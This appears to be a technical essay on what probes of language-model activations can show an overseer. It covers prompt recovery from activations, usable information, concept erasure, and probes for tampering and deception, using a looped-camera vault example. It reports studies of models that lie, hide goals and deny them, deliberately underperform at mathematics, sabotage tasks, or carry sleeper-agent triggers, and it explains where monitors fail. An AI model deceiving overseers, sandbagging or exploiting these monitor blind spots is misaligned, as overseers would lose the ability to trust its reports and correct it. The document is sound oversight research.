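### Rounding and noise

Rounding can make two nearby states identical. Let m be the smallest distance between any two states in a set. Von Strauss proved that the states stay distinct if each moves by less than m/2. If they can move by m/2 or more, the closest two can both move to the point halfway between them and become identical.

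Rounding every entry to the nearest multiple of a step δ moves a state with d entries by at most √d × δ/2. If the smallest distance between any two states is m, they all stay distinct when δ is less than m/√d. For 4,096 entries and a smallest distance of 0.62, δ must be below about 0.0097. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose steps are about 0.0078 between 1 and 2 but 0.0156 between 2 and 4, so the guarantee no longer holds once entries exceed 2. The states may still stay distinct, because the condition assumes the worst possible rounding errors.

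Von Strauss tested coarser rounding on last-token states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using prompts from a collection of 100,000 texts. Rounding to 8 bits produced no collisions, but rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. The method used one step size for each layer, set by the layer's largest activation, so a few extreme values made the rounding coarser for the rest. A better method might have avoided many of the collisions.

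Nikolaou and colleagues instead rounded the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits and found no collisions. This isn't a contradiction, since a network with rounded weights can still compute activations in higher precision. They also report that rounding more than doubled the smallest distance between states, but their 4-bit results show this for only one of three models, and they give two different full-precision distances for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.620 and 1.274.

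Distances between internal states can also become tiny without unusual rounding. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, studied pairs of sequences in which one had an extra copy of the final token. They proved that the two last-token states get arbitrarily close as the sequences grow, if information about position fades with distance. Attention takes a weighted average, and one more identical token hardly changes the average of a long run. In Gemma 7B, the difference between the states was already close to the limit of machine precision for prompts with about 50 repeated digits. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the states apart.

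This is compatible with injectivity. For any fixed maximum input length, the smallest gap between the last-token states of two different inputs is above zero, but it can shrink towards zero as the maximum grows. If the vault's log records "camera OK" 10,000 times in S and 9,999 times in F, the two last-token states could round to the same numbers. An overseer who can read the states at every position could still count the entries.

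Noise has a similar effect. Suppose the activations in S and F differ by a distance g along one direction, and the overseer's reading contains normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. With a threshold halfway between the two values, the error rate is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds g/(2σ). When g is four times σ, the overseer is wrong 2.3% of the time. When g is a hundredth of σ, the error rate is 49.8%, close to chance, even though the two distributions still differ.

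### Recovering a prompt from its activations

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from its activations. It needs the model's weights and the activations at every position of one layer. The activations at the first position depend only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces them. It keeps that token and moves to the second position, where only the second token is unknown.

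For a 20-token prompt to GPT-2 Small, which has a vocabulary of 50,257, this takes at most about a million trials. Someone who had only the state at the last position and could only guess would face about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts. The last state almost surely identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work the problem of recovering it efficiently from that state alone.

In the main test, SIPIT recovered every token of 100 such prompts, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took 65 minutes. SIPIT recovered all 10-token prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

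*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tested a different search, also on GPT-2 Small and with the final-layer states at every position. At each position, the method adjusts a continuous vector until it nearly reproduces the observed state, then checks the nearest real tokens. It recovered 35% of 10-token web prompts exactly with up to 600 adjustments and 100 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5% with 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 candidates. The activations contained equally complete information in both cases, so the improvement came from the extra computation. SIPIT, tested on 100 of these prompts, recovered all of them and was much faster.

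Most of the method's errors involved common words such as "the" and "and", whose embeddings lie close to many others. Names, numbers and technical terms were easier to recover. The method can also detect its mistakes without the original prompt, because a wrong token does not reproduce the observed state.

Results are much worse when the decoder receives only the last token's final-layer state. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained decoders for at most about 24 hours on one H100 chip to reconstruct whole prompts from this state. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the decoder recovered 34.8% of the tokens in 16-token passages but only 5.3% in 512-token passages.

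| Test | Activations available | Prompt length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues, GPT-2 Small | every position | 20 tokens | 100% of tokens |
| Słowikowski and Majewski, GPT-2 Small | every position | 10 tokens | 35% to 97.5% of web prompts |
| Badger, one-billion-parameter Llama | last position | 16 tokens | 34.8% of tokens |
| Badger, one-billion-parameter Llama | last position | 512 tokens | 5.3% of tokens |

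Badger concludes that language models keep little information about their input in this state. Autoencoders did much better. On 512-token passages, a transformer autoencoder recovered 43.3% of the tokens, compared with 5.0% for a decoder reading a similar transformer trained to predict the next token. The test may understate what the state contains, because when Badger froze the autoencoder and trained a new decoder, the score fell to 33.5% even though the encoder was the same. That drop is too small to explain the gap between the two kinds of model.

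Badger uses "information" in a different sense from Nikolaou and colleagues. A decoder could recover only 4.7% of tokens from an untrained transformer, yet the injectivity theorem also covers untrained networks. The states of an untrained network almost surely identify the prompt, but a decoder trained for a day can't recover the prompt from them.

### What injectivity does not give an overseer

The theorem concerns the relation between a prompt and its activations, so it does not cover facts that never reached the prompt. Even with a log, S and F could produce the same prompt if the log exceeded the model's maximum length and the software cut off the part that recorded the loop.

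Different activations also don't show that the model has worked anything out. A random network with no training on vaults still gives S and F different activations when their logs differ. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when a probe fails, it isn't because the information is missing. In exact arithmetic this is right for anything the prompt determines, but it doesn't help an overseer much. The overseer could use SIPIT to recover the log from the activations, but would still be unable to follow it.

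### Usable information

An overseer needs a measure that takes the reader's limits into account. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, introduced one. Let X be a signal, Y the fact that the reader wants to predict, and V the class of prediction rules that the reader can use. Each rule f turns a signal into a probability for every possible value of Y. The uncertainty that remains for the best rule in the class is

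H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f\[X\](Y).

H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the reader receives no signal. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

The class must also let readers ignore the signal, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear rules that predict a number with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, usable information is proportional to R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

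Encryption shows why the class matters. Suppose someone intercepts encrypted messages about an opponent's plans. The messages contain as much Shannon information about the plans as the original text, because a reader with unlimited computation could break the code. But a reader who can't break it learns almost nothing. Decryption adds no Shannon information, yet it raises the usable information from nearly zero to whatever the reader can learn from the plain text.

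Usable information can also increase from one layer to the next. In the earlier example, two activations match in state S and differ in state F. If the two states are equally likely, the pair carries one bit of Shannon information about the state. A logistic regression, which is a linear probe that outputs a probability, can do no better than predict 50% every time, so the usable information for this class of probe is zero. If the next layer computes whether the two activations differ, the same kind of probe can read the state directly, and usable information rises to one bit while Shannon information stays the same.

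This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which assumes the reader can do the processing itself. An unlimited reader can decrypt a message, so it gains nothing from receiving the decrypted text. A limited class of readers may include one that can interpret plain text but none that can decrypt a message and then interpret it. Processing can also reduce usable information, as encryption does, so a later layer may be easier or harder to read than an earlier one.

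Usable information is also easier to estimate than Shannon information, which is hard to estimate for signals with thousands of entries. Xu and colleagues proved that a sample gives a reliable estimate of usable information if the class of rules is simple enough. A trained probe gives a lower bound, because the best rule in its class predicts at least as well on average. If an overseer's starting uncertainty is one bit and the probe's average log loss is 0.3 bits, the activations contain at least 0.7 bits of usable information, apart from sampling error.

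Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, connect the measure to decisions. If a decision-maker's payoff is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome, its best average payoff is −H_V(Y | X). For a fixed starting uncertainty, more usable information means a higher best average payoff. This result covers only one payoff function, and for other decisions usable information can misrank signals, just as Shannon information can.

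Frey and Ethayarajh also show how much the measure depends on the reader. In more than six million product listings on Etsy, usable information about which products an AI agent would select rose by 0.143 bits after the release of ChatGPT. A study found little or no change for human readers.

### An overseer with the input and the weights

An overseer who has the input and the weights can calculate the activations, so with unlimited computation they would gain nothing in Blackwell's sense from reading them. If the map from inputs to activations is injective, that means only that the activations are at least as informative as the input to an overseer with unlimited computation.

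Activations are useful to a limited overseer partly because the model has already done some of the computation. The vault's log may contain enough information to show whether the feed is looped, but working that out would take thousands of steps of reasoning. If the model has carried out those steps and stored the answer in a simple form, a probe can read it with a single weighted sum. The overseer can get these activations by running the model, which is usually much easier than analysing the log independently.

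The weights also contain information from the training data. Suppose every log contains either code 17 or code 23. One means that the feed is live and the other that it is looped, but the overseer doesn't know which is which, and even unlimited computation on the log wouldn't reveal it. In the training data, however, code 23 may often be followed a few hours later by an empty pedestal. An activation that represents code 23 as a sign of a loop would then give the overseer information that the log alone can't.

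In Blackwell's terms, the meaning of the codes is part of the unknown state, and the weights are a second source of evidence about it. The activations are a garbling of the log and the weights together, but not of the log alone. Neither benefit is guaranteed. A model that never needed to predict the consequences of a loop may have learned nothing about the codes, in which case its activations would be another copy of the log that overseers can't read.

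### Three ways to lose a distinction

Probes sometimes detect a distinction in early layers but not in later ones. For example, the evaluation-awareness probe on Nemotron3-49B fell to near chance after the first few layers. If the injectivity theorem applies to that model, its last-token states still differ for any two different prompts, so the model may not have erased the distinction. A probe can stop detecting a distinction in three ways.

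A model erases the distinction between two states when its activations are the same for both. This can happen when the relevant fact never reached the input, when two tokens share an embedding, or when rounding makes the activations identical.

A distinction can also survive in exact arithmetic but become smaller than the rounding error or noise. Training can cause this by repeatedly shrinking a gap that doesn't help the model, as in the two-parameter example. Sevetlidis's classifier, which compressed its input to a single noisy number, probably lost much of the input's detail this way. If the noise comes only from rounding, an overseer with the input and weights could rerun the model at higher precision. The gap might also be larger in an earlier layer.

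In the third case, the activations differ clearly, but not in a form the probe can use. The random-random-XOR transformer may be an example, because linear regression failed on each layer separately even though the lowest layer still contained every token. A linear probe may also miss a small difference between S and F if activations vary widely with the length and wording of the log, though a reader who could account for that variation would see the difference.

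Linear concept erasure edits a model's activations so that linear probes can no longer predict a chosen concept, though the activations may still contain information about it. Researchers often use it to test whether a model relies on that concept. The edit makes the average activation the same for every value of the concept. Suppose a probe calculates a score w·x + b from the activations x, and its loss is a convex function of the score, as log loss is. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss for each value of the concept is at least the loss at the average score for that value. Those average scores are all equal, so the probe can't do better than giving the same score for every input.

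Two states can have the same average activations but different distributions. Suppose states S and F are equally likely and the activations have two entries. The first is −1 in S and 1 in F. The second is 0 in S, but in F it is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Replacing the first entry with 0 makes the averages the same, so the activations contain no usable information about the state for a logistic regression. But squaring the second entry still identifies the state every time. A later layer could do this and make the distinction linearly readable again.

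Even linear probes can keep some ability to classify. In this example, a rule that answers F whenever the second entry exceeds 0.5 is right 75% of the time. The guarantee doesn't cover this rule because counting errors isn't a convex loss.

In a real model, linear erasure usually leaves even more behind. Removing one direction from a state with 4,096 entries makes two prompts indistinguishable only if their states differed in that direction alone. This is very unlikely, so a reader with no computational limits could almost always still recover the prompt, and therefore any concept the prompt determines. "Erasure" here usually means that linear probes can no longer use the information.

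Further tests can sometimes show why a probe failed. If a nonlinear probe succeeds on the same activations, the distinction was present in a form that the linear probe couldn't use. If a probe succeeds only after the overseer reruns the model at higher precision, rounding had hidden the distinction. But if every probe tried fails, the overseer can't conclude that the distinction is gone, because a more powerful one might find it. To show that it is gone, the overseer needs an argument about how the activations arise, such as a proof that the two states give the model the same inputs.

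## What a probe can show about tampering and about deception

An overseer of the vault could train a probe to detect whether the camera feed is looped, or whether the model is lying when it says the feed is live. A tampering check tests for a fact about the world, which the model may not represent at all, while a deception check compares what the model represents with what it states. The two are easy to confuse because when a model knows about a loop and denies it, there is both tampering and deception to detect, but in other cases their results differ.

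### Four cases

Suppose the vault model also answers in words whether the feed is live. During a robbery hidden by a looped feed (F), the model may or may not represent the loop, and its answer may or may not report it.

| | Model answers "looped" | Model answers "live" |
|---|---|---|
| Model represents the loop | Honest report: only the tampering check has something to find | Lie: both checks have something to find |
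| Model doesn't represent the loop | Lucky guess: the tampering check has nothing to find | Honest mistake: neither check has anything to find |

The honest mistake, where the model's answer is wrong but matches what the model represents, is the easiest case to misread. The deception check correctly detects no lie, but an overseer who takes that result as evidence that the vault is secure will approve a robbery.

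If the activations merge F with a safe vault (S), the model's answers and any probe's readings have the same distribution in both states. The model can be wrong about the loop but can't lie about it, because its activations contain no information about the loop that it could hide. It could still contradict itself, for example if every night it represented the feed as live but answered "looped". A deception check could catch this, but it would do so equally often in S and F, so the overseer would learn nothing about the vault.

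Asking a model about its blind spots doesn't help. Mahran proves that a model gives the same report about itself for two inputs it merges, provided it sees them separately. Only an observer who can tell the inputs apart can detect the gap.

A real model might detect the loop in some logs and miss it in others. Suppose that in 45% of robberies hidden by a looped feed, the model detects the loop and admits it, and in 15% it detects the loop and lies. In the other 40%, its activations match those of a safe night and it answers "live", as it does on every safe night. After "diamond", the chance of a hidden robbery is 5.3%. An answer of "live" lowers it to 3.0%. If a perfect deception check then finds no lie, it falls to 2.2%. The check can't lower it further, because in every remaining robbery the model's answer is an honest mistake. A perfect tampering probe on the same activations would also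 leave 2.2%, so an overseer who wants a lower risk needs another source of information, such as the scale under the pedestal.

A model can also represent the loop and never mention it. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. Such a probe would correctly find nothing here, because silence is not a false statement. The overseer has to ask about the loop directly, so that the model either admits it or lies.

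### Reading the belief and the statement together

A probe can detect a lie at a single layer only if both the model's belief and its chosen statement are readable there. If only the belief is readable, the probe can't distinguish a lie about the loop from an honest admission, and if only the statement is, it can't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake.

Even when a linear probe can read both what the model represents and what it answers, it may not be able to tell whether the two match. Let b be 1 if the model represents the feed as looped and 0 otherwise, and let a be 1 if it answers "looped" and 0 otherwise. A linear probe can catch the lie in which the model represents a loop and answers "live", because only then is the score b − a above 1/2. But no weighted sum of a and b can flag both that lie and the opposite one, in which the model answers "looped" while representing the feed as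 not looped, without also flagging an honest answer. A later layer would have to compare the two first, as with the two matching activations in the discussion of usable information.

In early layers, the model may not have formed the belief yet. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) tested at which layers linear probes could read a secret bit (0 or 1) from Google's open model Gemma-2-9B. When the prompt stated the bit, a probe could read it by layer 4. When the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, the probe was at chance through layer 16 and became perfect only in later layers. A model that has to infer the loop from a long technical log might likewise represent it only in later layers.

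The statement can form even later. Chatbots usually choose each token at random according to the model's output probabilities. If the vault model gives "live" and "looped" equal probability, the activations before the answer don't determine which one it will give, so the overseer has to read activations after the answer has begun.

The belief may have faded by the late layers, because once the model has settled on "live", the final layer at the answering position no longer needs the belief behind that choice.

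Hollinsworth and colleagues reduce these problems by reading six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, at every token of the last exchange. They also often add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". The model's earlier statement is then part of the input, so the model can compare that statement with its belief while processing the question.

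### What a probe's success or failure implies

If a probe gives different readings for looped and live feeds, the representation separates the cases tested. The overseer still doesn't know whether the representation separates other cases, which feature the probe relies on, or whether that feature affects the model's behaviour. As Mahran showed, a probe's failure to separate two cases establishes a merge in the representation only if the probe loses none of the information it reads.

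Jayabahu's main experiment is an extreme example of a misleading failure. The prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report it truthfully to an "ally" but report the opposite to a "rival". Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time, then used only conversations with the ally to train a linear probe to read the true bit from the final layer.

The scores in this experiment, and in most of those below, are AUROCs. An AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect detector scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a score near 0 means the ranking is almost perfectly reversed.

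On conversations with the rival, the probe scored 0.006. A second probe, trained on conversations with both the ally and the rival, scored 1.000 on the same activations. An overseer who saw only the first score might wrongly conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth.

The first probe failed because of its training labels. With the ally, the true bit always matches the answer the task calls for, so the labels can't determine which of the two the probe learns to read. With the rival, the two are always opposite, so the probe's scores for detecting the truth and for detecting the required answer must add up to 1. A probe that scores 0.006 for the truth therefore scores 0.994 for the required answer.

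The remedy is not always available, because the second probe learned from labelled lies, and an overseer who has never caught the model lying wouldn't have any. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples as the first, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

Retraining a probe can also mislead. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B several differently worded instructions to deceive the rival. For one wording, a newly trained probe and a probe carried over from another wording both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly. On the rival conversations, the new probe scored 0.080 and the carried-over probe scored 0.986. An overseer who saw only the new probe's score might have attributed to the model a change that came from the probe.

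Training pressure can also make a model's activations less readable, so a drop in a probe's score after training may come from the model, the probe or both. Running the old probe alongside a new one helps to tell these causes apart.

A successful probe may find information that has little influence on the model's answers. The second probe could read the true bit from the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model, but when Jayabahu pushed the activations along the direction that probe had found, at most 2 in 1,000 answers became truthful at the layers and strengths tested.

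### What else a probe might be reading

A probe can succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with the property of interest. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest answers from four open models. In one of its tests, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although other tests show that it knows. For Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies were such denials. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without using any activations, gave an AUROC of 0.916.

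Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies with exactly the same words, "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. One set of detectors used the difference between the model's average activations when it played deceptive characters and when it played honest ones. At the middle layer, none of these detectors scored above the range for random directions on Llama's identical replies, so they had mostly been responding to the wording.

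Another detector compared questions that the model could answer with questions that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places. The researchers inserted the same denial after every question, so the detector couldn't rely on the wording of the reply. It separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. However, the questions differed enough that a classifier that read only their text told the two kinds apart 95% of the time, so the detector may have partly learned the topic or form of the question.

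A probe can also pick up information that the model only copied from its input. In Jayabahu's main experiment, the prompt stated the secret bit, so a perfect score may mean only that the model carried the bit forward. The version in which the model had to infer the bit is better evidence that it worked something out. A loop probe that responds to the words "playback started" in the vault's log would have the same weakness as the main experiment, since an overseer could find those words with a text search.

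Instructions are another possible confound. Researchers often train deception probes by telling a model to be honest in some conversations and deceptive in others. Jayabahu inserted replies that stated no value for the secret bit, so the replies were neither truthful nor deceptive about it. Probes still distinguished the two instructions. A probe that scores well on conversations with different instructions may therefore be detecting an instruction to lie, whether or not the model follows it.

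Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, test whether a probe is powerful enough to learn arbitrary labels. A researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels, and if it still does well, the original probe's success on the real labels is weak evidence about the representation. This test doesn't catch the confounds above. A probe that detects only the wording that accompanies real lies would pass, because it would fail on random labels, which are unrelated to wording. To rule out wording, researchers need lies and honest statements that use the same words. For the vault, they would need logs of looped and live feeds that match in length, style and topic.

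### Deciding which statements are lies

To test a deception probe, researchers need examples they know are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such examples are scarce. They worry most about strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A poker player who bluffs does this, but an opossum that plays dead is probably acting on instinct. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice may likewise be giving a trained response without trying to create a false belief.

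Role-play makes it harder to label replies as deceptive or honest. One widely used test casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. When Smith and colleagues gave this test to Gemini 2.5 Pro, it denied the breach but described its own posture and facial expression, as if writing a scene in a novel. When asked who would be most likely to send prompts from this test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A detector that finds no intent to deceive in this reply might be right, even though the test would count it as a failure.

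A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. But in the secret-agent test and others like it, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always worked. They conclude that the Qwen prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" would be an honest mistake rather than a lie.

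To identify a knowing falsehood, we need to know what the model believes, even if we don't need to know what it intends. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: the conversation clearly establishes it, the model says it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or training required the model to learn it. The first is the easiest to check. The second assumes that the model still holds the belief under pressure, which the Qwen example calls into question. The third assumes that training taught the model a belief and not just a way of speaking.

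Even with good labels, a probe might not work on new kinds of deception. Smith and colleagues compare a deceptive model to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may find each attack by searching through possible moves, without representing the concept of a discovered attack. A model could similarly deceive people in many situations without any shared internal feature for a probe to detect.

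### Benchmarks for measurement tampering

Tampering is easier to label, because researchers can build a situation in which they know what happened. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four data sets for this purpose. One is a version of the vault written as short Python programs. A protector and a robber take actions, and three measurements then report the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and whether its printed description mentions a diamond.

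The researchers call a case a real positive if the diamond is there and all three measurements indicate that it is. In a fake positive, the measurements look the same but the diamond is gone. In one example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, and earlier changes to the code fake the shine and the description.

The task simulates an overseer who understands only simple actions. The training set for the vault has 5,000 trusted examples, in which the measurements are always correct, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fake positives. The detector never sees the true labels for the untrusted examples. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one.

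The detectors start from a language model trained to predict the measurements. This training doesn't directly require the model to distinguish real positives from fake ones, since the measurements are the same in both. But robbers sometimes fake only some of the measurements, and to predict the measurements in those cases, the model has to track how each one can go wrong.

One technique uses these partial failures by training a probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree, in the hope that the probe will also respond to successful tampering. Mahran's theory explains why disagreement is informative. If someone controls one source and the overseer checks it against the others, the deception can work only between situations in which all the other sources give the same readings. A looped camera can't make F pass for S if a working scale shows that the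 pedestal is empty. The robber has to fake the scale too, and if that fails, the two readings disagree.

Another technique first erases the direction in the activations that predicts whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted examples. Any signal that remains may be closer to the truth about the diamond.

On the vault programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines, although the paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to a detector trained on the true labels. On a second data set, of stories about an AI with a profit target, probing for signs of tampering worked best but scored far below a detector trained on the true labels, which was near-perfect. A probe trained only on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so it tended to rank fake successes above real ones. Jayabahu's 0.006 was the same kind of reversal, and both probes were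 trained only on cases where the competing labels agreed.

In the most realistic data set, the task was to tell whether a program was correct or merely passed its tests. None of the new techniques came close to the detector trained on the true labels, and the simple baselines did better than the probes. Roger and colleagues attribute much of this to the difficulty of the task, since the underlying models were poor at predicting the test results. The data set also contained no strong evidence left behind by failed tampering.

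### Deception probes since 2024

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that behave badly only when a trigger phrase appears. Later that year, many of the same researchers reported that simple probes could catch such models. Smith and colleagues question whether these models deceive strategically or merely respond to a cue. If they merely respond to a cue, a probe's success shows that the activations distinguish triggered from ordinary prompts. This helps catch those models but gives little evidence about whether a probe would catch a model that plans its deception.

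In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and tested them on Llama-3.3-70B in more strategic settings. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the probes had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 but also partly responded to scenarios that were merely about deception. The deception was also visible in the conversations or in the model's written reasoning.

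A probe is less valuable if a monitor that reads the text can produce the same classification. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, measures how much a text monitor improves when it also receives the probe's readings for each token. The paper describes the gains from existing probes as "weak but encouraging". This fits the rule that a new monitor helps only if it distinguishes cases that the existing ones treat as the same. A probe that adds no information may still be worth having, because it takes much less compute to run than a second language model.

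Hollinsworth and colleagues obtained stronger results with more training data and more complex probes. They trained on about 153,000 conversations labelled for knowing falsehoods, nearly all of them written by models other than the ones they tested. One of their tests was SHADE-Arena, in which an agent does an ordinary task and, in some runs, is also instructed to complete a hidden harmful one. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on this test, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor that was given the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

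The practical difference is larger than that small gap suggests. With thresholds that allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the sabotage began than a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large language model. But the agents were instructed to sabotage, so the test can't show whether the probes would catch a model that chose to sabotage on its own.

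In another test, Hollinsworth and colleagues used probes on eight models that they or other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Two of these models can deny the same goal in the same words even though only one of them has it, so a monitor that reads only the conversation cannot tell the lie from the honest denial. On five of the eight models, the probes separated lies from honest denials with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997. Earlier probes had been ineffective on models from the same collection.

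The probes were not clearly better than asking the model whether it had been truthful. The researchers added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No", regardless of which answer it would have given. The median AUROC for this method was 0.913, slightly above the 0.908 of their most complex probe.

One of the eight models steers customers who want to rent computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only if its instructions say that the customer is a business. With business customers, the probe detected 94% of the model's false denials at a 2% false alarm rate. With customers on the free plan, the model behaves normally but gives the same denial, and the probe detected only 2% of those denials.

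Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it is dealing with free customers. If so, the probe's low score is correct because the model isn't lying, but an overseer who ran the check only in free conversations would miss the hidden goal. The low score alone can't show that the belief is absent, because the probe would also score low if it failed to detect the belief.

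They had more evidence for another of the eight models, which deliberately underperforms at mathematics. The probe's AUROC on this model's denials was only 0.63, but rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. The example may have given the model a belief it didn't previously hold in that context, or made an existing belief easier for the probe to detect.

### Hints that a model uses without saying so

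Some models now do part of their reasoning in vectors instead of words, which leaves no written steps for an overseer to read. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tests whether activations still reveal that such a model has relied on a hint. The aim is to detect how the model reached its answer. Relying on a hint is not tampering, and it does not necessarily involve a lie.

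The researchers gave versions of a small Llama model mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint, a sentence in which the user suggests the correct answer. A model counts as relying on the hint if it gives the suggested answer with the hint and a different one without it. The monitor receives only the run with the hint. Some models rarely followed hints at first, so the researchers trained all of them to follow them more often.

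The table compares two kinds of monitor on data sets they were not trained on. The text monitor is a language model that reads the question, the answer and any written reasoning. The probe reads the activations at the answer. CODI and SIM-CoT are two methods for training a model to reason in vectors.

| How the model reasons | Mathematics: text | Mathematics: probe | Questions: text | Questions: probe |
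|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| In words | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| In vectors (CODI) | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| In vectors (SIM-CoT) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

In mathematics, the probes did almost as well on hidden reasoning as on written reasoning. On multiple-choice questions they transferred less reliably. For SIM-CoT, the AUROC fell by 0.25 from its level on familiar questions and ended close to chance.

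Written reasoning was most useful when it contradicted the answer. In mathematics, when the model relied on the hint, its final answer failed to match its last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. On multiple-choice questions, where the model could more easily write a plausible justification for the suggested option, the rates were 26% and 7%.

A probe could also succeed here without detecting any copying. The hint is always correct, so a model that nearly always follows hints counts as relying on one almost exactly when it would otherwise have got the question wrong. A monitor could therefore do well by predicting which questions are too hard for the model. This may explain much of the mathematics result, since the text monitor scored 0.87 on the model with no reasoning, using only the question and the answer. On multiple-choice questions, the probe scored 0.88 on the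 same model and the text monitor scored 0.67, which is better evidence that the activations reveal something the text monitor couldn't infer.

Ferreira and colleagues trained a model with only about one billion parameters to rely on hints, so its activations may differ from those of a large model that picks up the habit without such training. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran a related test on much larger models, using hints that changed an answer the model had given ten times out of ten without them. They then asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. For Qwen3.5 models with nine billion parameters or more, their most complex probe detected false replies almost perfectly, and so did the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No".

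## Proposals for eliciting latent knowledge, and what they assume is there

Overseers can use a probe to answer only one question, chosen in advance. It would be more useful to ask a model anything about the vault and get an answer based on what the model represents. Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) called the problem of getting such answers eliciting latent knowledge. A solution can reveal only what the model represents, so ARC begins by arguing that a good predictor represents tampering.

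### The SmartVault's two reporters

In the original SmartVault story, the predictor, which forecasts the footage, is part of an AI that operates the vault's machinery. A search procedure tries many sequences of actions and chooses one whose forecast footage people would like. People judge only the footage because many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. Looping the feed is one way to produce footage they like, and a search that tries enough sequences may find it. The chance of a looped feed, 0.05 in the worked example, could therefore rise just because the search got better.

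ARC's proposed safeguard is a reporter, an extra output that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. Developers train it on nights that people fully understand, and hope it will also answer correctly about nights that nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in training. The direct translator puts what the predictor represents into human terms. The human simulator gives the answer that a person who saw the footage and the actions would believe.

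| State | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| S: safe, camera live | diamond | safe | safe |
| L: openly robbed | empty pedestal | robbed | robbed |
| F: robbed behind a looped feed | diamond | robbed | safe |

People label S and L correctly, and both reporters match those labels. The reporters differ only on F, which people can't label correctly if they believe the footage.

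### Does a good predictor have to know about the loop?

ARC's argument that the predictor knows about the tampering has four steps:

1. The predictor correctly forecasts a diamond on a night when a robber has taken it and looped the feed.
2. Once the feed is a loop, the picture no longer depends on what is in the room.
3. A predictor that ignored the loop would forecast the wrong picture, an empty pedestal.
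4. So the predictor takes the loop into account, and something in its calculations represents it.

The third step is weak. A predictor that detected the robbery but not the loop would indeed forecast an empty pedestal, but one that detected neither would correctly forecast a diamond. To forecast correctly in L as well, the predictor has to use something in the log that distinguishes the two kinds of robbery. Accurate forecasts therefore show that it separates F from L, but the overseer needs it to separate F from S.

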